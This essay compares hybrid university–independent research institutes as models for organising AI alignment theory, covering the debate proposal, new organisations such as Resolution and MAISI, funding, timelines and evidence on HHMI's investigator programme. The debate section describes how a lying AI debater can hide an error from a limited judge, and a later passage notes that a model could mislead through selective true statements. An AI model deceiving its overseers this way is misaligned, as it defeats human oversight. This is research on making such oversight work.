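# Hybrid university–independent research institutes as models for AI alignment theory

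## What a hybrid institute is and what alignment theory is

A hybrid institute is a research body that has its own budget and leadership but shares researchers, students or governance with one or more universities. The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, and the Broad Institute, a biomedical centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are two of the best known. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and on how to tell whether they do. The field is young and has no standard type of institution, and its funders have to choose between universities, independent nonprofits and hybrids of the two. Hybrid institutes have existed for decades in physics, biology and the study of complex systems.

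### What a university offers a theorist and what an institute offers

A theorist needs a salary, time to think, people to talk to and, usually, students. A university department provides all of these in return for teaching and administration. Under the University of Waterloo's *Policy 76* (2000), as amended in 2024, a new assistant professor has two probationary contracts, and the university normally considers tenure in the fifth or sixth year. Once it has granted tenure, it can end the appointment before retirement only for adequate cause or because of financial exigency. The professor normally teaches in two of the three terms each year, and supervises students and helps run the university year-round.

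Tenure suits theory because a hard problem can take years without yielding a publishable result, and few people will take that risk if their next contract depends on one. The power to grant degrees matters as much, because the prospect of a doctorate draws most young people into research. Doctoral students do a good part of the work in many theory groups and later take the groups' methods elsewhere. A department also employs people whom nobody would hire for a single research programme. For example, someone working on the mathematics of learning may have a logician as a colleague because undergraduates need logic courses.

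University duties are most burdensome at the start of a career. In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), Rubin and O'Shea observe that assistant professors soon give up hands-on research to meet the demands of grant writing, teaching and laboratory management. Both were leaders of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), the American research charity that built the Janelia campus in Virginia as an alternative to university life, so they had reason to stress the drawbacks of universities. They were also describing biologists, whereas a mathematician has no laboratory to manage and needs smaller grants, but spends as many hours teaching.

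An independent institute can choose its own subject, funding and hiring rules. HHMI chose brain circuits and new imaging methods as Janelia's subjects because it judged that they had too little support for their promise. A university department has much less room to concentrate, because it has to staff a whole curriculum. The Arc Institute's *The Arc Model* describes a biomedical institute that pays for its investigators' laboratories in full, so that their careers do not depend on grant applications and quick publications. Janelia hired about a fifth of its group leaders straight from graduate training, without the years of temporary postdoctoral work that universities expect.

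Most independent institutes cannot grant degrees. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico, is not an accredited academic institution and grants no degrees, according to its *SFI In Depth*. Janelia grants none either, and the 23 students who had earned doctorates for research there by 2019 received them from Cambridge, Chicago or Johns Hopkins. Many institutes also do without tenure, although an independent institute can offer it. The Perimeter Institute's *Tenure Track Faculty Appointment* (2025) advertises a tenure-track post in the institute itself, at the border of physics and AI. The security of such a post depends on the institute's income, which may come from a few donors and governments.

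People combine the two forms to get the institute's freedom without giving up the university's students and permanence. The formal connection this requires can be small. According to the Perimeter Institute's *PhD students* page, a resident student works with a supervisor at the institute and receives the degree from a partner university where that supervisor has a full or adjunct appointment. An adjunct appointment is limited to specified duties, which at Waterloo can include co-supervising students. That one appointment lets an institute that grants no doctorates train doctoral students. A supervisor with a full university post, however, owes work to two institutions, and each can ask for more than its share.

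### Terms for the different kinds of post

In a cross-appointment, one person holds posts at two institutions, which agree on how to divide the person's time, salary and duties. For example, in the University of Waterloo's *Tenure-Track Faculty Position*, the applied mathematics department and Perimeter sought one person to be a professor in the department and an associate faculty member at Perimeter, starting in July 2026. The person would build a research programme, supervise graduate students and teach undergraduates and graduates.

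Institutions use "joint" and "cross-appointed" differently, so it helps to check local usage when comparing contracts. Waterloo calls a post "joint" when two units share the salary, and "cross" when the person is formally associated with a second unit that pays none of it. The University of Toronto's *Budgetary and Non-budgetary Cross-Appointments* guidance uses "budgetary cross-appointment" for a post with a shared salary. The Perimeter Institute's *2025 annual report* (2025) describes its associate faculty as "cross-appointed".

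A resident researcher is someone whose main workplace is the institute, regardless of who pays their salary. The Broad has 23 core faculty members who keep their primary laboratory in its buildings, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue, and all are on the faculty of MIT, Harvard or a Harvard-affiliated hospital. They are resident researchers, unlike the Broad's more than 350 associate members, whose primary laboratories are at the universities and hospitals.

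External faculty belong to the institute and visit it, but work for another employer. The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes new 2025 external professors* (2025) lists ten people who all kept their jobs, including a biologist at the University of Washington, a vice-president of Google, and Dana Randall, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

A term appointment lasts a fixed number of years, may be renewable, and carries no tenure. Arc's core investigators, for instance, have renewable eight-year appointments.

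### Six institutes compared

Perimeter, Broad, Janelia, Arc, Santa Fe and Flatiron (a centre for computational science in New York) differ in who employs their researchers and how much they leave to universities.

| Institute | Founded | Legal form | Who employs the researchers | Tie to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter Institute | 1999 | Independent not-for-profit | Perimeter employs its own faculty; associate faculty also have a university post | Cross-appointments; students take doctorates at partner universities |
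| Broad Institute | 2004 | Independent nonprofit since 2009 | MIT, Harvard or an affiliated hospital employs the faculty | MIT and Harvard share in its governance; students take degrees at their home institutions |
| Janelia Research Campus | 2006 | Campus of HHMI, a nonprofit | HHMI | Separate by design; outside universities grant its students' doctorates |
| Arc Institute | 2021 | Independent nonprofit | Arc | Investigators may hold university faculty posts; doctoral students come from Stanford, Berkeley and UC San Francisco |
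| Santa Fe Institute | 1984 | Independent nonprofit | Santa Fe employs a small resident faculty; external faculty stay with their home employers | External faculty, most of them at universities |
| Flatiron Institute | 2016 | Division of the Simons Foundation, a private foundation | Simons Foundation | Some scientists also hold university posts; joint projects |

Perimeter dates its founding to 1999, when Mike Lazaridis, the founder of the smartphone company RIM, gave $100 million to establish it, but the Perimeter Institute's *Perimeter timeline, 25th anniversary* dates the start of research to October 2001. The Broad spent its first five years as a partnership between MIT, Harvard, Harvard's hospitals and the Whitehead Institute, a neighbouring biomedical institute. It became a permanent nonprofit on 1 July 2009, as the Broad Foundation's *World's Leading Genomic Medicine Institute Accepts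 First $100 Million Installment* (2009) records. According to the Broad Institute's *Eli and Edythe L. Broad announce $400 million endowment*, the endowment made this change of legal form possible, and both universities would continue to help govern the institute. The donors, Eli and Edythe Broad, had given their first $100 million to test the approach. They and the universities therefore had several years of results before they made the institute permanent.

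The Broad is the most closely tied of the six, since other institutions employ its whole faculty. Janelia is the least. Rubin and O'Shea list geographical separation from "the dominant academic culture" among its defining features, and HHMI placed it on the Potomac, 55 kilometres upstream from Washington, with on-site housing and programmes of conferences and visitors to offset the isolation. Flatiron is separate because the Simons Foundation runs it as an internal research division. The Flatiron Institute's *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025) advertisement offers posts in the foundation's offices with its staff benefits. Flatiron's university ties come through individuals such as Lorenzo Sironi, whom the Simons Foundation staff list gives as both a research scientist there and an associate professor of astronomy at Columbia.

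Janelia and Flatiron therefore fit the definition of a hybrid institute loosely at best. They serve as contrasts as much as models, because they show what an institute can do when it employs its researchers outright and depends very little on universities.

### Alignment theory through one example

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, is a clear example of the theoretical side of AI alignment. People train AI systems by rewarding good answers, but this stops working once the questions are too hard for people to tell a good answer from a bad one. The paper proposes a game in which two AI systems receive the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is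 zero-sum, and both systems are trained to win. The judge doesn't have to solve the original problem, only to settle the small points that decide the debate.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and a toy case shows how that could happen. Debater A announces a false total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers, and debater B objects. The judge has time only to add a few pairs of numbers and look up one entry in the list. The judge asks A for the total of each half of the list. If the two totals don't add up to the one A announced, the judge catches A at once. If they do, at least one of them must be false, because the announced total is false. B points to a false half, and A has to split it in two and give a total for each part, at least one of which must again be false. After twenty such rounds, A has committed itself to a false value for one number. The judge looks it up,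 and A loses. The judge has done twenty additions and one look-up instead of more than a million additions.

A also wins when A is the honest one, because A gives true totals at each step and, whatever B challenges, the trail ends at a number that matches the list. Telling the truth is therefore a winning strategy, meaning that it succeeds against any opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made the general point with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks a written argument from one adviser can settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP,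 though nobody has proved it.

That result depends heavily on perfect play. In the toy case, B could add up long lists. If B instead knows that A's total is false, perhaps from some other record, but cannot do the sums, B can only guess which half contains the error. If A confines the error to one half each time, B has to guess correctly twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million games. In every other game, the debate ends at a correct number and the judge rules for the liar. Real questions raise a worse version of this problem, in which a long argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. Alignment researchers call such arguments obfuscated. Much of the theory of debate is a search for conditions that rule this out: limits on what the debaters can compute, restrictions on the kinds of question, or changes to the rules. A person judging the debate may also get even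 a small claim wrong if a skilled debater words it well.

A complete proof that honesty wins would not show that training produces honest debaters. Such a proof concerns the game's equilibria, the states in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, but training determines where a real system ends up. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others are setting up to work on alignment theory, treats this as a central problem. Its founders consider debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. They want what they call asymptotic guarantees, theorems that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time, data and similar quantities. Researchers have proved such results for some algorithms that learn from reward, but not for neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. Resolution's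 founders do not expect to prove them for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then move actual practice as close to those assumptions as they can. How much confidence this justifies depends on how far a real system departs from the assumptions, which is partly a matter for experiment.

Three other lines of work bear on the same problem. Learning theory studies what a system will learn from given data and a given training procedure, and how it will behave in situations the data did not cover. Work on heuristic arguments looks for ways to explain and predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, with less certainty than a proof gives. One use would be to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to turn up in testing. Agent foundations studies what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs and to choose well,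 including when the system is part of the world it reasons about.

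## How alignment theory is organised now and what it needs from an institute

Alignment theory researchers work in small nonprofits, university departments, AI companies and a team inside the British government. The field has no equivalent of the Perimeter Institute or the Broad. In 2026 one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed up to $170 million to two new organisations. Resolution, which receives most of the money, is hiring theorists as its own staff. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to bring university mathematicians to California for a semester at a time.

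### Resolution

Resolution opened in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It brings together researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that works on singular learning theory. That theory describes how a system learns when many settings of its internal parameters produce the same behaviour, as in neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper and AISI's chief scientist, heads the research. Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join the nonprofit. The founders want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large group in Berkeley, California, and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

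Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million and is its only funder so far. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The money will pay salaries well above academic and nonprofit norms, though Resolution will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It will also pay for access to AI models for reasoning and to processors for small and medium-sized experiments. If semi-automated research works, the founders hope to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million, from several sources.

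Resolution's founders argue for one large body mainly because the branches of alignment theory can fill each other's gaps. Timaeus's work, for example, may show when during training an intervention has the most effect on a model, but not which behaviour to aim for. Debate and similar methods can specify that behaviour, but they run into trouble unless researchers know what rules of thumb a model tends to learn. Work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists from another branch might settle. Groups in separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, and the founders think superintelligence may arrive about that soon. Their evidence is mostly their own experience of AISI and Timaeus working together. Two groups that chose to merge were probably more likely than most to work well together, and nobody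 has yet tried the same thing with five or six branches.

A large organisation can also spread fixed costs, such as security, across all its teams. Good security matters because AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack it. The founders expect a single organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones.

Small teams have strong leaders, distinct cultures and little to coordinate. To keep those advantages, Resolution has a federated structure: a handful of research directors control the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas and report to Irving. The agent foundations team, which joined after the launch, will test how much disagreement this structure can accommodate. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen expects the team to disagree at times with the rest of Resolution about research priorities. He thinks most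 AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying it. He also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might speed up AI progress in general, though his best guess is that it will not. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its own work.

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problems of security and access to models. They stayed outside because they may find only obstacles to alignment, and they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They admit that urgent work could narrow Resolution's research in the same way.

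The founders concede other drawbacks too. A shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and Resolution will recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. It does not plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring, and it may reduce their opportunities by hiring researchers who could have taught them. The founders regard this as a loss because healthy sciences have drawn many of their new ideas from contact between generations. A large organisation may also attract money that smaller ones would otherwise have received. To offset these drawbacks, Resolution offers a small budget for grants to outside researchers, open publication by default and cooperation with organisations that train people. Gillen's team is a partial exception on training, since it plans to hire interns and junior researchers later.

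### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he would work on safety at OpenAI. At the time he considered a machine-learning laboratory the best place for him to do that work, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. In September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's introduction to a newspaper interview. Tsimerman is the institute's scientific director.

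MAISI is an American nonprofit with no parent university or company. Coefficient Giving provided its first $10 million, and it is looking for other funders. It will work with OpenAI, other AI companies and safety organisations. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. The first full semester begins in January 2027.

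Press accounts do not make clear whether these people will keep their university posts. A one-semester stay suggests that they are visitors on leave from permanent jobs, but Jackson writes that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Both could be true if MAISI pays its visitors for the semester. Hemmadi reports that Tsimerman took leave from Toronto. If the others do the same, MAISI will be more like the Santa Fe Institute, whose external faculty also belong to universities, than like Resolution.

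MAISI takes its research seminars, working groups and guest lectures from university mathematics departments, but its approach to publication is different. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, it will bypass peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes, blogs or other quick formats. Tsimerman says that MAISI has no interest in credit and would be glad if someone else solved the problem before it opened. Giving up credit is easier for a Fields medallist than for an assistant professor, whose promotion depends on it. MAISI may therefore mainly suit mathematicians who already have tenure, unless departments agree to count such work towards promotion.

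### Smaller institutes and training programmes

The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which has no connection with the Arc Institute, is one of the most influential older groups. It has eight employees, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times report. Its researchers work on heuristic arguments about neural networks. One of them, Mike Winer, left a promising career in physics to join in 2024. Unlike Perimeter, the center has no formal university partner, but mathematicians from Berkeley visit and attend talks there.

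Simplex, another small organisation, applies computational mechanics to neural networks. Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about how much information about a process's past is needed to predict its future. Resolution's founders list Simplex and the Alignment Research Center among the excellent institutions that are growing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a newer independent nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. RESI aims to write exact definitions of safety, design mechanisms that provably meet them, and show which goals are impossible under given assumptions.

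Iliad supplies people to these groups. It describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, and in 2026 it ran three- and four-week courses and a three-month mentored fellowship in London. It selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. Short programmes suit people who already have a mathematical education, because a few weeks is enough to introduce the field's problems but not to teach the mathematics.

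### The case for universities

The Alignment Project funds researchers at their existing institutions. AISI launched it in July 2025 with support from other governments, philanthropies and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. By then the fund had reached £27 million. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some include computing and expert advice.

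The grants in such a programme can support professors who are unlikely to resign their chairs to join a new nonprofit. Among the recipients, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will study the control of AI systems using mechanism design, the economic theory of how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way of training neural networks that reaches each possible solution with a known probability. With ordinary methods, researchers find it hard to predict which solution a training run will settle on.

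PIBBSS is a nonprofit that brings academics into the field. In the call for its 2026 research residency, which includes Iliad, it writes, "Academics are extremely well positioned to contribute to this crystallization of the formal machinery," meaning the mathematics that would make informal ideas about alignment exact. PIBBSS considers researchers with high academic standards crucial if alignment is to become a fully developed science.

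OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, similarly argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that future breakthroughs may change which approaches to alignment are useful, so outside teams should work from assumptions different from its own. It adds that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage." This supports an independent institute as much as a university. But only universities have doctoral students and such a wide range of researchers. No institute will ever employ people from 466 institutions, and nobody knows in advance which discipline will produce the idea that is needed.

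The weakness is that the funding is short-term. PIBBSS offers to help its residents find funding for a further 6 to 24 months. A professor with tenure can use a grant like that to free up time or hire an assistant, but a young researcher without tenure soon has to apply again. University researchers also have to fit the work around teaching and other duties. Some of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project went on to found Resolution. They still expect great research from universities and small nonprofits, but they think this research moves too slowly to keep up with AI companies.

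A few arrangements fall in between. The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, and the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence jointly offer two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, according to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* brought mathematicians together at the University of Sydney for nearly six weeks in late 2025. Both are small hybrid arrangements, and neither provides a permanent post in the subject.

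An institute for alignment theory, whatever its form, has to cope with a shortage of qualified people, weak agreement on what counts as progress, limited access to the strongest AI models, the growing use of AI to write proofs, and the possibility that little time is left.

### Few qualified people

There are many good mathematicians, and in 2026 more of them than usual are open to changing subject. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by an academic, reports that colleagues who disbelieved warnings about AI a year earlier now ask what they should do. Senior researchers are also leaving for AI companies, which can pay more than any institute.

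Far fewer people can tell which mathematics bears on alignment. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, warned applicants to one of its agent foundations projects that someone with excellent mathematics but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. People acquire that judgement mostly by working with someone who has it. In 2023 Timaeus already thought the field was limited mainly by its number of senior researchers and the time they had for mentoring. It wanted to bring established scientists into the field because the young people already there would take years to become senior.

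An institute therefore has to train strong mathematicians in alignment theory without taking too much time from the few people who can teach them. Resolution plans to hire only experienced researchers, which avoids the teaching but does not add to the number of alignment theorists. MAISI's plan could increase that number faster, because a professor who learns the subject in a semester can go home and supervise students in it. That depends on the visitors continuing the work after they return, and MAISI has not yet received its first group.

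### Weak agreement on progress

Alignment theorists can check each other's proofs as reliably as any mathematicians can, but they disagree about which theorems would make AI systems safer. A mathematician moving into the field, who writes as kubuondr, judged the mathematics of the Alignment Research Center's programme solid but its case for safety unclear. Among the other organisations, Resolution wants guarantees about training methods, RESI wants definitions and mechanisms, and Gillen's team wants a new theory of what minds are.

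RESI's founders think alignment theory could follow the example of cryptography. Cryptographers defined a secure cipher as one from which an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing about the message. That definition let them prove that particular ciphers were secure if certain mathematical problems were hard, and agree on what counted as an improvement. Alignment may be harder because people cannot list everything they want a powerful AI system to do or avoid, whereas a cipher's designer knows exactly what the cipher should hide. RESI partly allows for this, since it expects impossibility results to sometimes force researchers to restate the problem.

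Until the field settles on such definitions, an institute has to hire people and renew their posts without an agreed test of success. Iliad selects people for mathematical strength, which referees can recognise even when they disagree about alignment, but this cannot show whether five years of someone's work were worth funding. AISI scored its applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team, then sent the shortlist to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Scoring relevance and actionability requires the judgement on which experts differ. If a director decided alone, the institute would end up with one person's view of the field. Resolution's federated structure reduces that risk, but Coefficient Giving is currently the only funder that can decide whether the whole organisation continues.

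### Access to the strongest models

Some theory can be done on a blackboard, but other work needs the most capable AI systems, either to explain them or to use them as tools, and companies often use these systems internally before releasing them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an internal OpenAI model produced the more than 700 mathematical papers that the company published in October 2026. Theorists outside the company could read the papers but could not query the model.

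The Simons Foundation (2026) announced an agreement in October under which Anthropic and OpenAI will supply AI tools and computing to researchers it supports, alongside a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and a great deal of computing. Access through a grant depends on the company's continued goodwill and may not extend to unreleased models.

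Resolution's founders expect that independent groups will need serious security to use companies' models, and that in some cases a company may be unable to share them at all, because others also decide who gets access. Security conflicts with much of what makes a hybrid institute useful. Every visiting professor, shared student and cross-appointed colleague is another person with access, and a university office is much harder to secure than a private building. An institute could limit model access to a small resident group, but visitors would then gain less from coming. Resolution's founders would like to share their automation tools with other organisations, but do not know how that will fit with the security that model access requires.

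### Proofs written by AI

In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, in May. Reese Pathak, a statistician who visited the Alignment Research Center, said that AI systems solve in hours problems he had expected to work on for years. Understanding AI interviewed about 20 mathematicians. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future, and a fair number had found it helpful in limited ways, but Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at the work they now do.

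If proofs become easy to produce, the scarce skills will be stating the right theorem and understanding the answer. A proof assistant, software that checks a proof line by line, can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions are the right ones. For example, a theorem might show that a training method almost never produces a model that lies, where lying means asserting something the model internally represents as false. The theorem could be true even if the model constantly misled people by choosing which true things to say. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They plan to check the theory against experiments, which could reveal mistakes that proof-checking misses.

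The volume of results is also a problem. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, and the Simons programme will pay for workshops where people evaluate AI-assisted results. An alignment institute would need engineers to build and maintain its automated tools and a budget for running models. It would also need enough senior people with free time to read the results, and senior people are already in the shortest supply.

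### How much time there is

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, is known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who published its model of AI progress in December 2025, acknowledged that predicting superhuman AI takes much intuition and guesswork. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. If that trend held for three years, the length would double eight or nine times, and a system that can now do a day's work on its own could do roughly one to two years' work. The estimate does not establish that the same would be true of research, where long tasks may be harder in ways that their length does not capture.

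The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) put it at 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute set a high standard, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could speed up alignment research, or become dangerous, well before it met that standard, so this forecast conflicts less with the earlier one than the dates suggest. In other work from 2026, the institute noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

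Most alignment theorists lean towards short timelines, but their views are hardly independent. Critics quoted by Antena 3 regard the Berkeley community as an echo chamber whose members live together, work in the same office building and make the same grim predictions. An institute that puts everyone in that building makes it easier for them to talk, but they may also come to share a mistaken view of how much time they have.

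An institute's priorities should depend on which forecast it accepts. If it expects superintelligence soon, it should hire experienced people at once, pay for AI models and publish without waiting for referees. If it expects superintelligence much later, it should train students, since they will do most of the work. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 and takes five years will finish in 2032. That is too late to help if superintelligence arrives within three years, but it leaves time for about fifteen years of research if the median superforecaster is right.

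## How to tell whether an institute's structure made it productive

An institute's success is weak evidence that its rules work, and so a weak reason to copy them when designing an alignment institute. Famous institutes tend to hire people who were already doing excellent work and to give them more money than they had before. Few people also remember the institutes that had similar rules and failed.

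Hiring alone can account for most of an impressive record. Suppose the average researcher in a field writes one important paper every five years. An institute recruits people who wrote two every five years at their universities, and they write 2.2 every five years at the institute. The institute can truthfully report that its researchers are more than twice as productive as the average, but they were twice as productive before they came. Their output rose by 10%, and the institute's structure and money together can have added at most that much.

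This assumes that the recruits would have maintained at least their old rate elsewhere. Institutes tend to hire people whose careers are taking off, and moving did not raise the output of someone who would have reached 2.2 anyway. An institute can also hire people just after a lucky run. If they would otherwise have slipped back to 1.7, an output of 2.2 is a gain of about 30%. The true gain therefore depends on what the recruits would have produced without the institute, which nobody observes.

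Now suppose the institute also spends twice as much on each researcher as a university does. The extra money yields 0.2 of a paper every five years, but it could instead support another average researcher, who would write one paper in that time. The institute could still be the better choice if its researchers write papers that no average researcher could, but counting papers cannot show whether they do.

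Studying only the institutes that survived is also misleading. Most well-known institutes may have patient funders and a strong director, but the funders of institutes that closed or faded may have been just as patient. Finding out whether these features matter requires studying both groups.

### Howard Hughes investigators and similar scientists

A fair test would use a lottery to decide which of many similar scientists received an institute's support. The best substitute so far is a study of a funding programme. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; final version in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biomedical scientists in HHMI's investigator programme with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for funding medical research. Unlike the group leaders at Janelia, HHMI's investigators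 stay at their own universities and hospitals, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of bringing people together in one building.

HHMI appoints investigators for several years, usually five at the time, and lets them change direction freely. Outside experts of high standing review the work, and an investigator who loses the appointment gets two more years of money to wind down or find other support. The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a specified project for three to five years, after which the scientist competes for renewal. Azoulay and colleagues checked that HHMI was as tolerant in practice as on paper. At the first review it ended 15.5% of appointments, and the number of papers an investigator had published made no measurable difference. At the second it ended 28%, and output mattered a good deal. Manso had earlier shown in a mathematical model that early leniency combined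 with later reward for success is the best way to get people to try untested approaches.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists of similar age and field who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They used prizewinners as controls because they had no information on the runners-up. The prizes are small one-off grants, so the winners still needed NIH money to run their laboratories.

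The two groups were not equally strong at the start, so Azoulay and colleagues weighted the controls. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment, *p*, from the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory, previous NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory, and weighted each control in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*). A control with an even chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of one-ninth, so the comparison relies mainly on the controls who most resembled the scientists HHMI chose. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no control could match and 45 controls with almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 investigators and 348 controls. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

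| Papers counted | HHMI gain over controls, unweighted | HHMI gain over controls, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 44% | 97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the weighted figures because a simple comparison of changes assumes that both groups were on the same path beforehand, and HHMI tended to appoint people who had just had a productive spell. With only 69 investigators, the estimates are imprecise. Given the standard error on the 97% figure, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 20% to more than 200%.

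The gain for HHMI's investigators also took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups performed similarly. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive in about three years, so a funder who shares their forecast cannot wait for this kind of evidence.

People who take more risks should also fail more often. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues counted as a flop any paper that ranked lower by citations than everything the same scientist had published before the appointments. HHMI's investigators had about a third more flops than the controls, which Azoulay and colleagues argued is hard to explain if HHMI merely picks talented people and takes credit for their work. But by the same method, HHMI's investigators also published about a quarter more papers in total, so the share of their papers that flopped rose only slightly. They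 also published more papers that ranked in the bottom quarter of the whole field, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The subject keywords on the papers are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because they do not depend on how well the work turned out. The keywords on HHMI investigators' earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less than the controls' did, so the investigators had moved further from their old topics. Their keywords were also newer, but only by about half a year, when the average keyword was 23 years old.

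Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out other explanations. HHMI's judges may be good at spotting people who are about to do something new and would have done it without HHMI's support. The best students and postdoctoral researchers may also choose HHMI laboratories. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 controls trained 90. HHMI's investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers.

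HHMI's programme combines long appointments, freedom, expert feedback and generous budgets, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. A funder who copied only the long appointments might not get the same gain. It is also unclear whether the programme would work for less exceptional people. Azoulay and colleagues warned that its feedback takes a lot of senior scientists' time and might get worse if the programme grew. That is a particular problem for alignment theory, where senior people are already scarce.

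### Criticism and later evidence

The most detailed criticism is a December 2020 review on the blog Nintil, which found no attempt to challenge the paper among the more than 400 works that had cited it by then. The review's main objection is that HHMI's investigators started too far ahead of the controls for any weighting to correct the difference. Before appointment, they averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, against 3.7 for the controls.

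As in the example of the recruits, we can subtract the early papers from the career totals. This leaves 12.5 top papers for HHMI's investigators and 4.2 for the controls, a ratio of about 3. HHMI's investigators began with 2.3 times as many top papers as the controls, so most of the gap was there from the start, and the ratio grew by about 30%. Weighting should improve on this rough calculation, but only if the weights account for what HHMI's judges saw.

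The weights probably missed a good deal, since by Nintil's reading the model behind them explained only about 16% of the variation in who received an appointment. The unexplained part could bias the comparison, because the judges looked closely at each remaining candidate's record and plans, and what they learned may also predict later success. Some controls may also have looked strong enough for HHMI because of a few lucky years and then fallen back to their usual level, which would have opened a gap even if HHMI's support had done nothing. The controls' output of highly cited papers did fall in later years, which is consistent with this explanation.

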